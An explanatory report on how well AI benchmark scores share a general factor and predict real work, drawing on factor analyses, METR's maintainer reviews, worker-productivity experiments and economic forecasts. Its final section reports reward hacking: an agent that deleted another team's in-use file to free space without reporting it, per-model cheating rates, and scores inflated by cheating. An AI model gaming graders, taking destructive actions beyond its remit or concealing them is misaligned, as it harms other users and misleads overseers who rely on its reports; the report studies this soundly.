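Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and film recommendations. The average correlation between the sets was .64. It fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

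A factor analysis of the original scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the question sets shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and also stretched the score scale near 0% and 100%, the analysis instead gave three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

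The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Size explains only part of the general factor in these models. Stretching the scale without including size had already produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. With the effect of size removed, the average correlation was still .48, a clear positive manifold. The largest component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%, which is within the typical range for human tests.

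### Does it only track time?

Companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as a particular amount of reasoning before it answers. Zhu kept the 421 configurations with scores on enough of the 12 benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 that had scores on all 12.

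Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tasks. OpenAI's GDPval contains professional tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work on a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model uses software tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

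All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared each factor's eigenvalue with those from a table of random numbers of the same size. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a factor accounts for, with each benchmark contributing one unit. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, while random data rarely gave a first factor above 1.79. The second factor's eigenvalue was .91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce, so the comparison supported keeping only one factor.

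Zhu also extracted three factors, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first of the three accounted for 74.5%. Release date statistically accounted for about half of the variance in models' scores on that first factor (*R*² = .505).

A time trend can create a general factor even if the skills behind the benchmarks have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a leaderboard lists equal numbers of models from 2024 and 2026. Within each year, scores in mathematics and law are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The 2026 models average 30 points higher in both subjects. Across the whole list, each subject's variance is 10² + 15² = 325, and the covariance between the two subjects is 15² = 225. The correlation is therefore

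225 / 325 = .69.

With 12 such benchmarks, the first component would account for about 72% of the variance, close to the figures for real models. Similarly, newer phones have better cameras, faster chips and sharper screens because manufacturers improve all the parts each year, not because a general ability makes each part better.

In this invented leaderboard, the general factor would disappear if we compared only models from the same year. In the real one, it remained when Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and the rule still kept one factor. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and its 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. The share only compares the factors with each other, so it doesn't show how much the common variance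 itself shrank. The fall in the average correlation that Kearns reported is easier to interpret for that purpose.

Release date is a proxy for everything that improves from year to year, including training data, algorithms and computing power, so controlling for it also removes the effect of real progress. A factor that tracks release date can still help a buyer, since a newer model is probably better at most things.

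### What else makes a model population different?

Many models are closely related. A developer may release one model in several sizes or run it with more or less reasoning, and other developers may adapt it. Counting each version as a separate test taker is like counting one student's repeated attempts as different people, so Ilić and Gignac removed more than five sixths of their models. Near copies don't seem to have produced the factor in Zhu's data, because its share rose to 90.2% when each model counted only once.

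Kearns points out two other differences. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so a leaderboard isn't a representative sample of the models they trained. Average human scores also drift slowly over decades, whereas the population of models changes quickly, so a factor found among the models of 2024 may not describe those of 2026.

Developers also tend to train their models on similar internet text with similar methods, and a better method can spread across the industry and raise many scores together. Each of the explanations for the general factor in people could also apply to models, but another obvious possibility is that an outside influence improves all the abilities at once. To help separate these explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics is in their training data, and check whether the copy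 trained on more mathematics is also better at law.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

A general factor makes it harder to show that a benchmark measures a particular ability. Two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. If a reasoning test agrees as well with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test, its scores are weak evidence of a separate reasoning ability.

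Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both requirements by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then left out eight that barely separated the models or whose answer format had distorted the scores. For the other 48, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

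Models that scored well on one capability test tended to score well on others, and this pattern was mostly as strong between tests of different concepts as between tests of the same concept. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which were correct, first from one ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Using separate scores raised accuracy by only .011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with .016 for two reasoning tests. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" were therefore not useful for prediction.

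Safety tests with the same label, by contrast, often ranked the models quite differently, especially tests of bias and of refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). A good score on one bias test is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on another. This doesn't prove that either test is flawed, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated faults.

Some safety tests also fall outside the positive manifold. Models that did better at declining harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also declines harmless ones. Separate scores improved prediction much more for these pairs, by .062. A single "safety" score would hide this trade-off.

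Scoring format also affected the results. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some compare a written answer with a fixed solution, and some use another language model to judge the answer. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (.275 against .138 in a regression that included both). When Desai and colleagues classified benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, the effect of the concept vanished. This resembles the ratings method factor in the Army's Project A.

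BBQ, a well-known test of bias, may measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on such questions agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A company that reports only BBQ accuracy as evidence of low bias may mainly be showing that its model reasons well.

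Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing the concepts. If that factor dominates all the capability tests, it could hide real but smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. The models may therefore have distinct abilities even though their rankings in this study don't separate the two concepts.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu asked the same question about economic benchmarks, setting the plan and the thresholds for success before analysing any data. If these benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss, they should form their own factor after the effect of release date is removed. They did not, because the rule for how many factors to keep retained only the general factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the first. So did a test of hard coding problems and a test of general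 knowledge that penalises wrong answers, so "economic" is a doubtful name for what the group has in common.

Zhu then used a different test, which was to predict a benchmark that played no part in fitting the predictor. For example, Zhu removed the GDPval scores and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. A formula learned from four of the groups how scores on the other 11 benchmarks relate to GDPval, and then predicted the GDPval scores of the fifth group. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, and then did the same for the other economic benchmarks. These are the averages for the four:

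| What the formula uses | *R*² | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | .46 | .74 |
| Simple average of the other 11 benchmarks | .77 | .47 |
| First of three factors | .11 | .95 |
| All three factors | .81 | .43 |
| All three factors, plus facts about the model | .80 | .44 |

A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in a held-out economic benchmark (a correlation of about .88). No ability test predicts job performance nearly this well, but here both the predictor and the criterion are benchmarks, and the same company ran them under the same conditions.

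The average also predicted results much better than a model's release date and size did, so the general factor carries information beyond both. Kearns found the same when predicting how the best models would do on a set of questions. The average squared error was about two and a half times as large when predicting from size alone as when predicting from scores on the other question sets.

The first factor's poor result probably comes from the method, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the importance of a general factor. Zhu rotated the three factors so that each would represent a distinct group of benchmarks, which spreads what all the benchmarks share across the three factors. The simple average is the better stand-in for a general factor here.

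Using three factors instead of the average raised *R*² from .77 to .81. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it was clear for each of the four economic benchmarks except τ²-Bench. It was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks. The scores therefore contain some structure that a single average misses, but that structure is not specific to economic tasks.

The gain appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, which predict a score from a weighted sum and discourage extreme weights. It reversed with random forests and gradient boosting, which split the models into groups by their scores and predict an average for each group. These tree-based methods usually need more data than 96 cases. Even when given only the simple average, they predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately than the weighted sums did. The weighted sums are therefore the better guide, but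 the result should be checked on a second data set because it reverses with the method.

Zhu's two tests measure different things, although Zhu describes them as disagreeing because the economic benchmarks formed no separate factor but several factors predicted them better than one average did. Neither test shows whether an economic benchmark adds information that the others lack. A high *R*² is evidence that it does not, because a benchmark that the others could predict perfectly would be redundant. The 11 predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not run the stricter test of predicting all four from academic tests alone.

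### Why a good prediction may not help to choose a model

The *R*² of .77 applies to models that vary widely in strength. A buyer usually chooses from a shortlist of similar models, so range restriction is a problem here too.

Suppose the models on the shortlist have only half the spread of the whole leaderboard on the benchmark that the buyer cares about. Their variance is then .25 instead of 1. If the prediction errors stay the same size, the error variance is .474², or about .225, and the *R*² on the shortlist falls to about

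1 − .225 / .25 = .10.

With the three factors, the error variance is .433², or about .187, and the *R*² would be about .25. The additional factors barely improve prediction across the whole leaderboard but could improve it considerably for this buyer. Zhu also recommends comparing models released at about the same time, since a ranking of models released months apart mostly shows which are newer.

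Some models also fall far from the general pattern. The three-factor formula predicted GDPval especially well, with an *R*² of .88, but a version of Grok 4.3 without extra reasoning scored more than one standard deviation higher than the formula predicted.

Other benchmarks may depart from the general factor too. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They argue that ARC-AGI scores fail to predict which models people prefer or how well models do practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting information. They plot the comparisons but don't give correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell how weak the relationship is. The results are still a reason not to assume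 that every hard test measures the general factor well.

### Can a cheap test predict an expensive one?

GDPval is expensive because experienced professionals write and check its tasks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to predict its results with much cheaper tests. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write requests for help that would save the worker time. Another model checked that each request was realistic and answerable. This produced 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations for less than $1,000 in total, compared with their estimate of at least $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

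They ran ten models on these requests and had a language model judge the answers. In each occupation, they then compared the models' ranking with their ranking on GDPval. The rank correlation averaged .67 across 43 occupations. That is a strong result for such a cheap test, but it rests on only ten models. In a single occupation, a correlation of .67 among ten models has a 95% interval of roughly .07 to .91. Averaging removes only part of this uncertainty, because the same ten models appear in every occupation.

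Ordinary benchmarks also predict GDPval, so it is unclear whether the occupational tests add anything to them. Wan and colleagues report that their tests did as well or better in most comparisons, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. They compared their tests with one ordinary benchmark at a time, but an average of many benchmarks would be harder to beat, as the results of Zhu's test suggest.

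Their other results also suggest a strong general factor. The same models tended to come first whatever the work, and rankings from two different sets of 20 work activities had an average correlation of .86. Activities differed more in how well they separated the models than in how they ranked them. Tests of giving instructions or advice separated the models well, but tests of keeping records hardly did, so a buyer could probably choose a cheap model for that work.

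### From public scores to hidden tests

Contests offer a more direct check, because organisers can rank the same entries on a public test and again on unseen tasks. One such contest, the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge, drew 149 teams, mostly undergraduates and early-stage start-ups. They built AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, to help maintain industrial equipment. One track tested how well the agents planned the work, and another tested how well they carried it out.

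*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) reports a rank correlation of −.13 between teams' public and hidden scores on the execution track. Among these teams, public rank was almost no help in predicting hidden rank. However, there were only 13 teams, and the *p*-value was .71, which means that if the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear in about seven of every ten such samples.

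*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by an IBM-led group, reports the same correlation of −.13. Its 95% interval is about −.64 to .45, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. On the planning track, which had 20 teams, the correlation was .69. The public scores there were still too optimistic, since the average fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores among them, so many were tied.

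The planning result shows that a ranking can carry over fairly well even when the scores do not. An organiser who used the public list to pick the best planner would have chosen reasonably but overestimated how well that planner would perform.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that developers should judge agent rankings by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks that produced the ranking and its rank on other tasks. It proposes three tests, each harder than the one before:

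| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | The tasks, but not their type | Rank agents on some of the benchmark's tasks and check the ranking on the rest |
| Transfer between subsets | The type of equipment | Rank agents on cooling machines and check the ranking on hydraulic pumps |
| Adversarial rewording | The wording, but not the task | Rename "Chiller 6", shift the dates or add irrelevant details |

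The group had not yet run these tests. It would consider failure on held-out scenarios serious, but it thinks passing would be uninformative because the new tasks are so similar to the old ones. As evidence that harder transfer is a problem, it cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues, which found rank correlations between benchmarks of .32 to .85.

The paper also proposes a score for each agent, which starts from its average result and subtracts a penalty if its rank or results vary a lot. The score measures the agent's consistency, which is different from predictive validity. In hiring, predictive validity is a property of the test rather than of any one applicant, because it is a correlation across many applicants. An agent that does equally badly on every task is perfectly consistent, and a benchmark can predict its failures very well. The group has not chosen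 the penalty weights, so nobody can yet check whether the score would pick better agents than a simple average.

The group would count a rank correlation below .85 on at least two of the three tests as part of the evidence for its position. That threshold is so high that even the correlation of .81 between English children's reasoning scores at 11 and their GCSE results would fall below it. If two sets of tasks correlated at .80, results on the first would still predict results on the second well, although they might not show which of the top three agents to buy.

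## Do benchmark scores predict how AI systems do in real work?

A benchmark can predict scores on other benchmarks but predict performance at work poorly, because benchmarks share features that most jobs lack, such as complete instructions, one task at a time and an automatic check of the answer. Hundreds of psychological studies compare people's test scores with their later job performance. For AI models there are a few useful experiments, but each lacks something that a full test of predictive validity would need.

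### What would a full test need?

A full test would need benchmark scores for a dozen or more models and a measure of how well each model did at real work. That measure should not reuse the benchmark's grading. For example, a chain of repair shops could randomly assign one of 15 models to each shop's office staff, count how many invoices later needed correcting, and correlate the counts with the models' benchmark scores. Random assignment matters because the best-run shops might otherwise choose the best models.

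The number of models matters as much as the number of workers, because each model supplies only one data point for the correlation between benchmark scores and real work. In a study of a hiring test, each employee supplies one. With five models, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant, and with 13 models about .55, no matter how many people use each model.

Most field studies can't show how well benchmark scores correlate with performance in real work, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't, using one model or whatever tools were current. They can show that a particular AI system helped, but not whether a model with a higher score would have helped more.

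Whether a benchmark predicts well also depends on who needs the prediction. A buyer wants to know which of two models will do better, and a manager wants to know how often a model will succeed at a given job. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark and complete 10%, 30% and 50% of a company's jobs. The correlation is 1.00, so the buyer can rely on the ranking. But a manager who expects the best model to complete 80% of the jobs will overestimate its success rate by 30 percentage points. An economist who wants to forecast national productivity also needs to know how many companies will use the models and for what.

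### Would maintainers accept code that passes the benchmark?

The closest thing to a full test concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a code change, called a patch, and a program runs tests to check it. In a real project, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, reads the patch and decides whether to add it.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed the patches that had passed the automated tests and, to check the tests, 31 that had failed. METR counted failed patches as rejected because the tests had wrongly failed a good patch on only one of the 27 problems in that check.

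Maintainers' decisions vary, as supervisors' ratings do. To measure this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by .68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points lower. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

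The adjusted gap depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of that range.

The study also gives some evidence on whether the benchmark ranks models correctly. It covered 95 problems:

| Model | Problems passed on the automated tests | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
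|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 (32%) | Fewest problems passed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 (54%) | Many more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 (63%) | Hardly any more accepted patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT-5 | 61 (64%) | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 (66%) | Better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

The large difference in scores between the two oldest models also appeared in the maintainers' decisions. The nine-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly did not appear there, because many of the extra patches that passed the tests still weren't good enough to accept. GPT-5 scored a point higher than Claude Opus 4, although its code was worse. A buyer could therefore trust a large difference in scores more than a small one. Five models are too few for a useful estimate of the correlation.

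METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to pass. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models.

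The gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates may also have widened over time, though METR considers the evidence weak. Scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference shrank to 4 points when METR counted only models that were the best at their release, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

Forecasts that extend a benchmark trend depend on whether the gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work stays constant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person, had doubled about every seven months for six years. It argued that the trend would still point to agents doing days or weeks of work within a decade even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so an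 overestimate of that size would delay any milestone by about 23 months. But if the gap grows every year, the delay grows too.

### Do stronger models help workers more?

METR's maintainers judged models that worked alone. To find out whether a stronger model makes a person more productive, researchers have to give different workers different models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, rather than by benchmark scores. When a model had been trained with ten times the compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

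A larger experiment under the same main title, by Merali (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising financial reports, analysing experiments and making presentation slides. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and workers earned double pay for a grade of 5 or more. Having any model at all raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. These are the results for stronger models:

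| Outcome | Difference between models |
|---|---|
| Time per task | 8% less for each year by which the model was newer |
| Time per task | 6% less with ten times the compute, which could easily be chance (*p* = .31) |
| Grade of the model's answer when it worked alone | .51 points higher with ten times the compute |
| Grade of the worker's answer with the model's help | No difference |

The last two rows cover only analysis and writing tasks, which Merali could give to the models alone. A model's grade when working alone is in effect a benchmark score for the same tasks, so comparing it with the grades of workers who used that model comes close to a test of predictive validity. The strongest models scored more than 6 points alone, compared with 3.52 for workers without AI. But workers who used these models averaged about 4.35, no more than workers who used the weakest ones. The models' own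 grades therefore did not predict the quality of the work people produced with them.

Merali's explanation is that people can improve an answer that is a little better than their own but tend to make a much better one worse. A consultant who doesn't recognise that a model's report is excellent may rewrite the best parts. If Merali is right, a benchmark that tests the model alone would be a better guide for a company that hands the whole task to the model than for one whose staff edit the result. But this doesn't hold for every job, since grades in the translation experiment rose with stronger models.

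The evidence that newer models save workers more time is weaker than it looks. Merali counted workers with no model as if they had used one from November 2022, so the comparison between newer and older models also includes the difference between having a model and having none. If 13 models, released at even intervals from 3 to 33 months after that date, all saved workers exactly 20% of their time, and the group without a model were as large as each of the others, Merali's method would still show a gain of about 3% for each year of progress. Most of the 8% a year that Merali found could still come from better models, but a comparison among the 13 models alone would be more convincing.

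The gains also differed by type of task. Time fell by 10.7% a year on analysis and writing, and by 4.8% a year on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% fall was not statistically distinguishable from no change. However, workers used the models through a simple chat window with few tools, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do on such tasks.

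### Developers with older and newer tools

METR's experiments with software developers compare two periods instead of many models. In the first, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and compared how long the tasks took. The developers used the AI tools available between February and June 2025. Fortune reported that they expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down.

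At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems without help. Predicting time saved from those scores would have given the wrong answer for these developers, who already knew their projects well.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) compares the results:

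| Trial | Change in time per task when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers refuse. Some participants also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

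A trial underestimates AI's benefit when developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up, much as range restriction makes a hiring test's validity look lower than it is. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer leaves out two in five of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving in the trial falls to about 19%.

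METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial showed. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes the newer data as a sign that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed developers up materially. The models' benchmark scores also rose over that period, so the two trials support the view that models with higher scores help more. But the tools around the models also improved, and developers had more practice with them, so two points in time can't show how much of the change the scores predicted.

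A survey by METR (2026) also suggests this. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected that to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The staff may have been more careful because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

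### How well will a model do on a given job?

Even when newer models are better on average, their average success rate can be far from their success rate on a particular task. OpenAI measured this among its own researchers, who hand much of their work to coding agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

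The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of work. If four fifths of a team's tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, its agents would succeed about 68% of the time. With the opposite mix, the same agents would succeed about 36% of the time. The Marines' aptitude scores similarly predicted navigation much better than shooting.

OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long they would take a person:

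| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. If agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones in both months, the overall rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if the share of easy tasks grew from about 8% to 65%. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Researchers could also have come to trust the agents and given them harder work, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

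These rates don't measure usefulness, because a tool that needs help more than half the time can still be very valuable to someone who notices when it goes wrong. The 25% estimate for serving code counts only tasks that agents completed alone, so some of the other 75% may have ended well after a researcher stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents all of that 75% as failure. In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

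The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues in general terms against reading too much into high scores. It describes systems that answer expert questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A person who passed the same expert exams could almost certainly count the objects, so what we know about people's scores is a poor guide to what a model's score implies. The examples date from early 2026, and newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses.

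One response is to build benchmarks from real work, like the work samples that employers use in hiring. OpenAI's GDPval does this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, aims to measure how much remote work AI systems can automate.

Realistic tasks should make a forecast more reliable, but the forecast still needs to be checked. Merali notes that GDPval and similar benchmarks grade what a model produces alone, and in the experiment with consultants and analysts, the quality of that output did not predict the quality of what people produced with a model's help. METR suspects that its findings on code also apply to the variant GDPval-AA when people use it to forecast how much a model would help in ordinary work. To check GDPval properly, researchers would give models with different GDPval scores to workers in the 44 occupations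 it covers and compare the results.

### What will the economy show?

Forecasts about the economy depend on many things besides what a model can do. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast several benchmark scores and some effects on the world for the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to review their forecasts:

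| What they forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
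| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmark scores closely, apart from Cybench, but their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. Epoch AI puts the real figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But even if the forecasters had started there and assumed that revenue would triple, the fastest growth that many of them expected, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

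Epoch AI discusses a popular view that models become more impressive as quickly as optimists expect but more useful only as quickly as sceptics expect. Revenue beat the optimists' forecast, which counts against the second half of that view. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

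Revenue is also a flawed measure of economic benefit. It includes money from companies that try AI and gain nothing, and it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. A forecast based on benchmark scores could therefore be right about revenue but wrong about productivity.

Predicting how many people use AI from benchmark scores is even harder, because the same models are available in countries with very different rates of use. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

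Some economists forecast the effect on productivity by multiplying a few estimates together. Merali's 2025 paper does this for the United States over ten years:

gain = share of tasks that AI affects × gain on each task × labour's share of costs.

Merali takes 19.9% for the first and 57% for the last from earlier research. To estimate the gain on each task, Merali starts with the experiment, in which workers with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute. Merali then assumes that tasks take 8% less time with each year of progress and uses the fifth year to represent the decade. The gain on each task is therefore 1.813 / .92⁵ − 1, or 175%, and the gain for the whole economy is about 20%.

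Other assumptions about the gain on each task give very different results in the same formula:

| Assumption | Gain on each task | Gain for the economy |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from early studies of call centres and writing tasks | 27% | 3% |
| Merali's starting gain, with no further progress | 81% | 9% |
| Progress at the rate for tasks with several steps (4.8% a year) | 132% | 15% |
| Progress at the average rate (8% a year) | 175% | 20% |

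Merali used the earlier study of translators to forecast at least 6.9%. The largest figure could be too high because it relies on the time trend, which may partly reflect the difference between having a model and having none, and because it extends gains on 26-minute tasks to whole jobs. It could also be too low, because the experiment gave workers little more than a chat window and Merali's calculation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research.

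## What weakens a benchmark's predictions, and how could a benchmark be validated?

Benchmark scores predict performance at work imperfectly, partly because most jobs involve more than a benchmark covers. Scores can also rise without any improvement in a model's work, and buyers often compare models that are too similar for a benchmark to separate.

### Training on the test

Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on large amounts of internet text, so the training data may include the answers. Researchers call this contamination.

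Suppose two models would each solve 60% of questions they had never seen, but one of them trained on 30% of the benchmark's questions and gets all of those right. That model scores .30 × 100% + .70 × 60% = 72%, which puts it 12 points ahead, even though the two would score the same on new questions.

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give contamination as the likely reason and recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions secret.

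A benchmark can become a worse predictor even if nobody trains on its questions. Research teams keep methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop those that don't, so their methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. As with coaching that teaches only the test, forecasts of how often the models will succeed then become too high, and the models' ranking also changes if some gain more than others.

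### Cheating that passes the grader

An automatic grader checks whatever is easy to check, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. A grader that measured only the free space would have passed the agent.

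Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
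| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark could behave very differently at work if one cheats more often. Cheating rates alone don't show how much cheating raises scores on other benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the increase for 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the average score came from cheating. Some models gained much more than others, which distorts the ranking as well as the scores.

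Audits probably miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a language model to check each agent's actions for cheating, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

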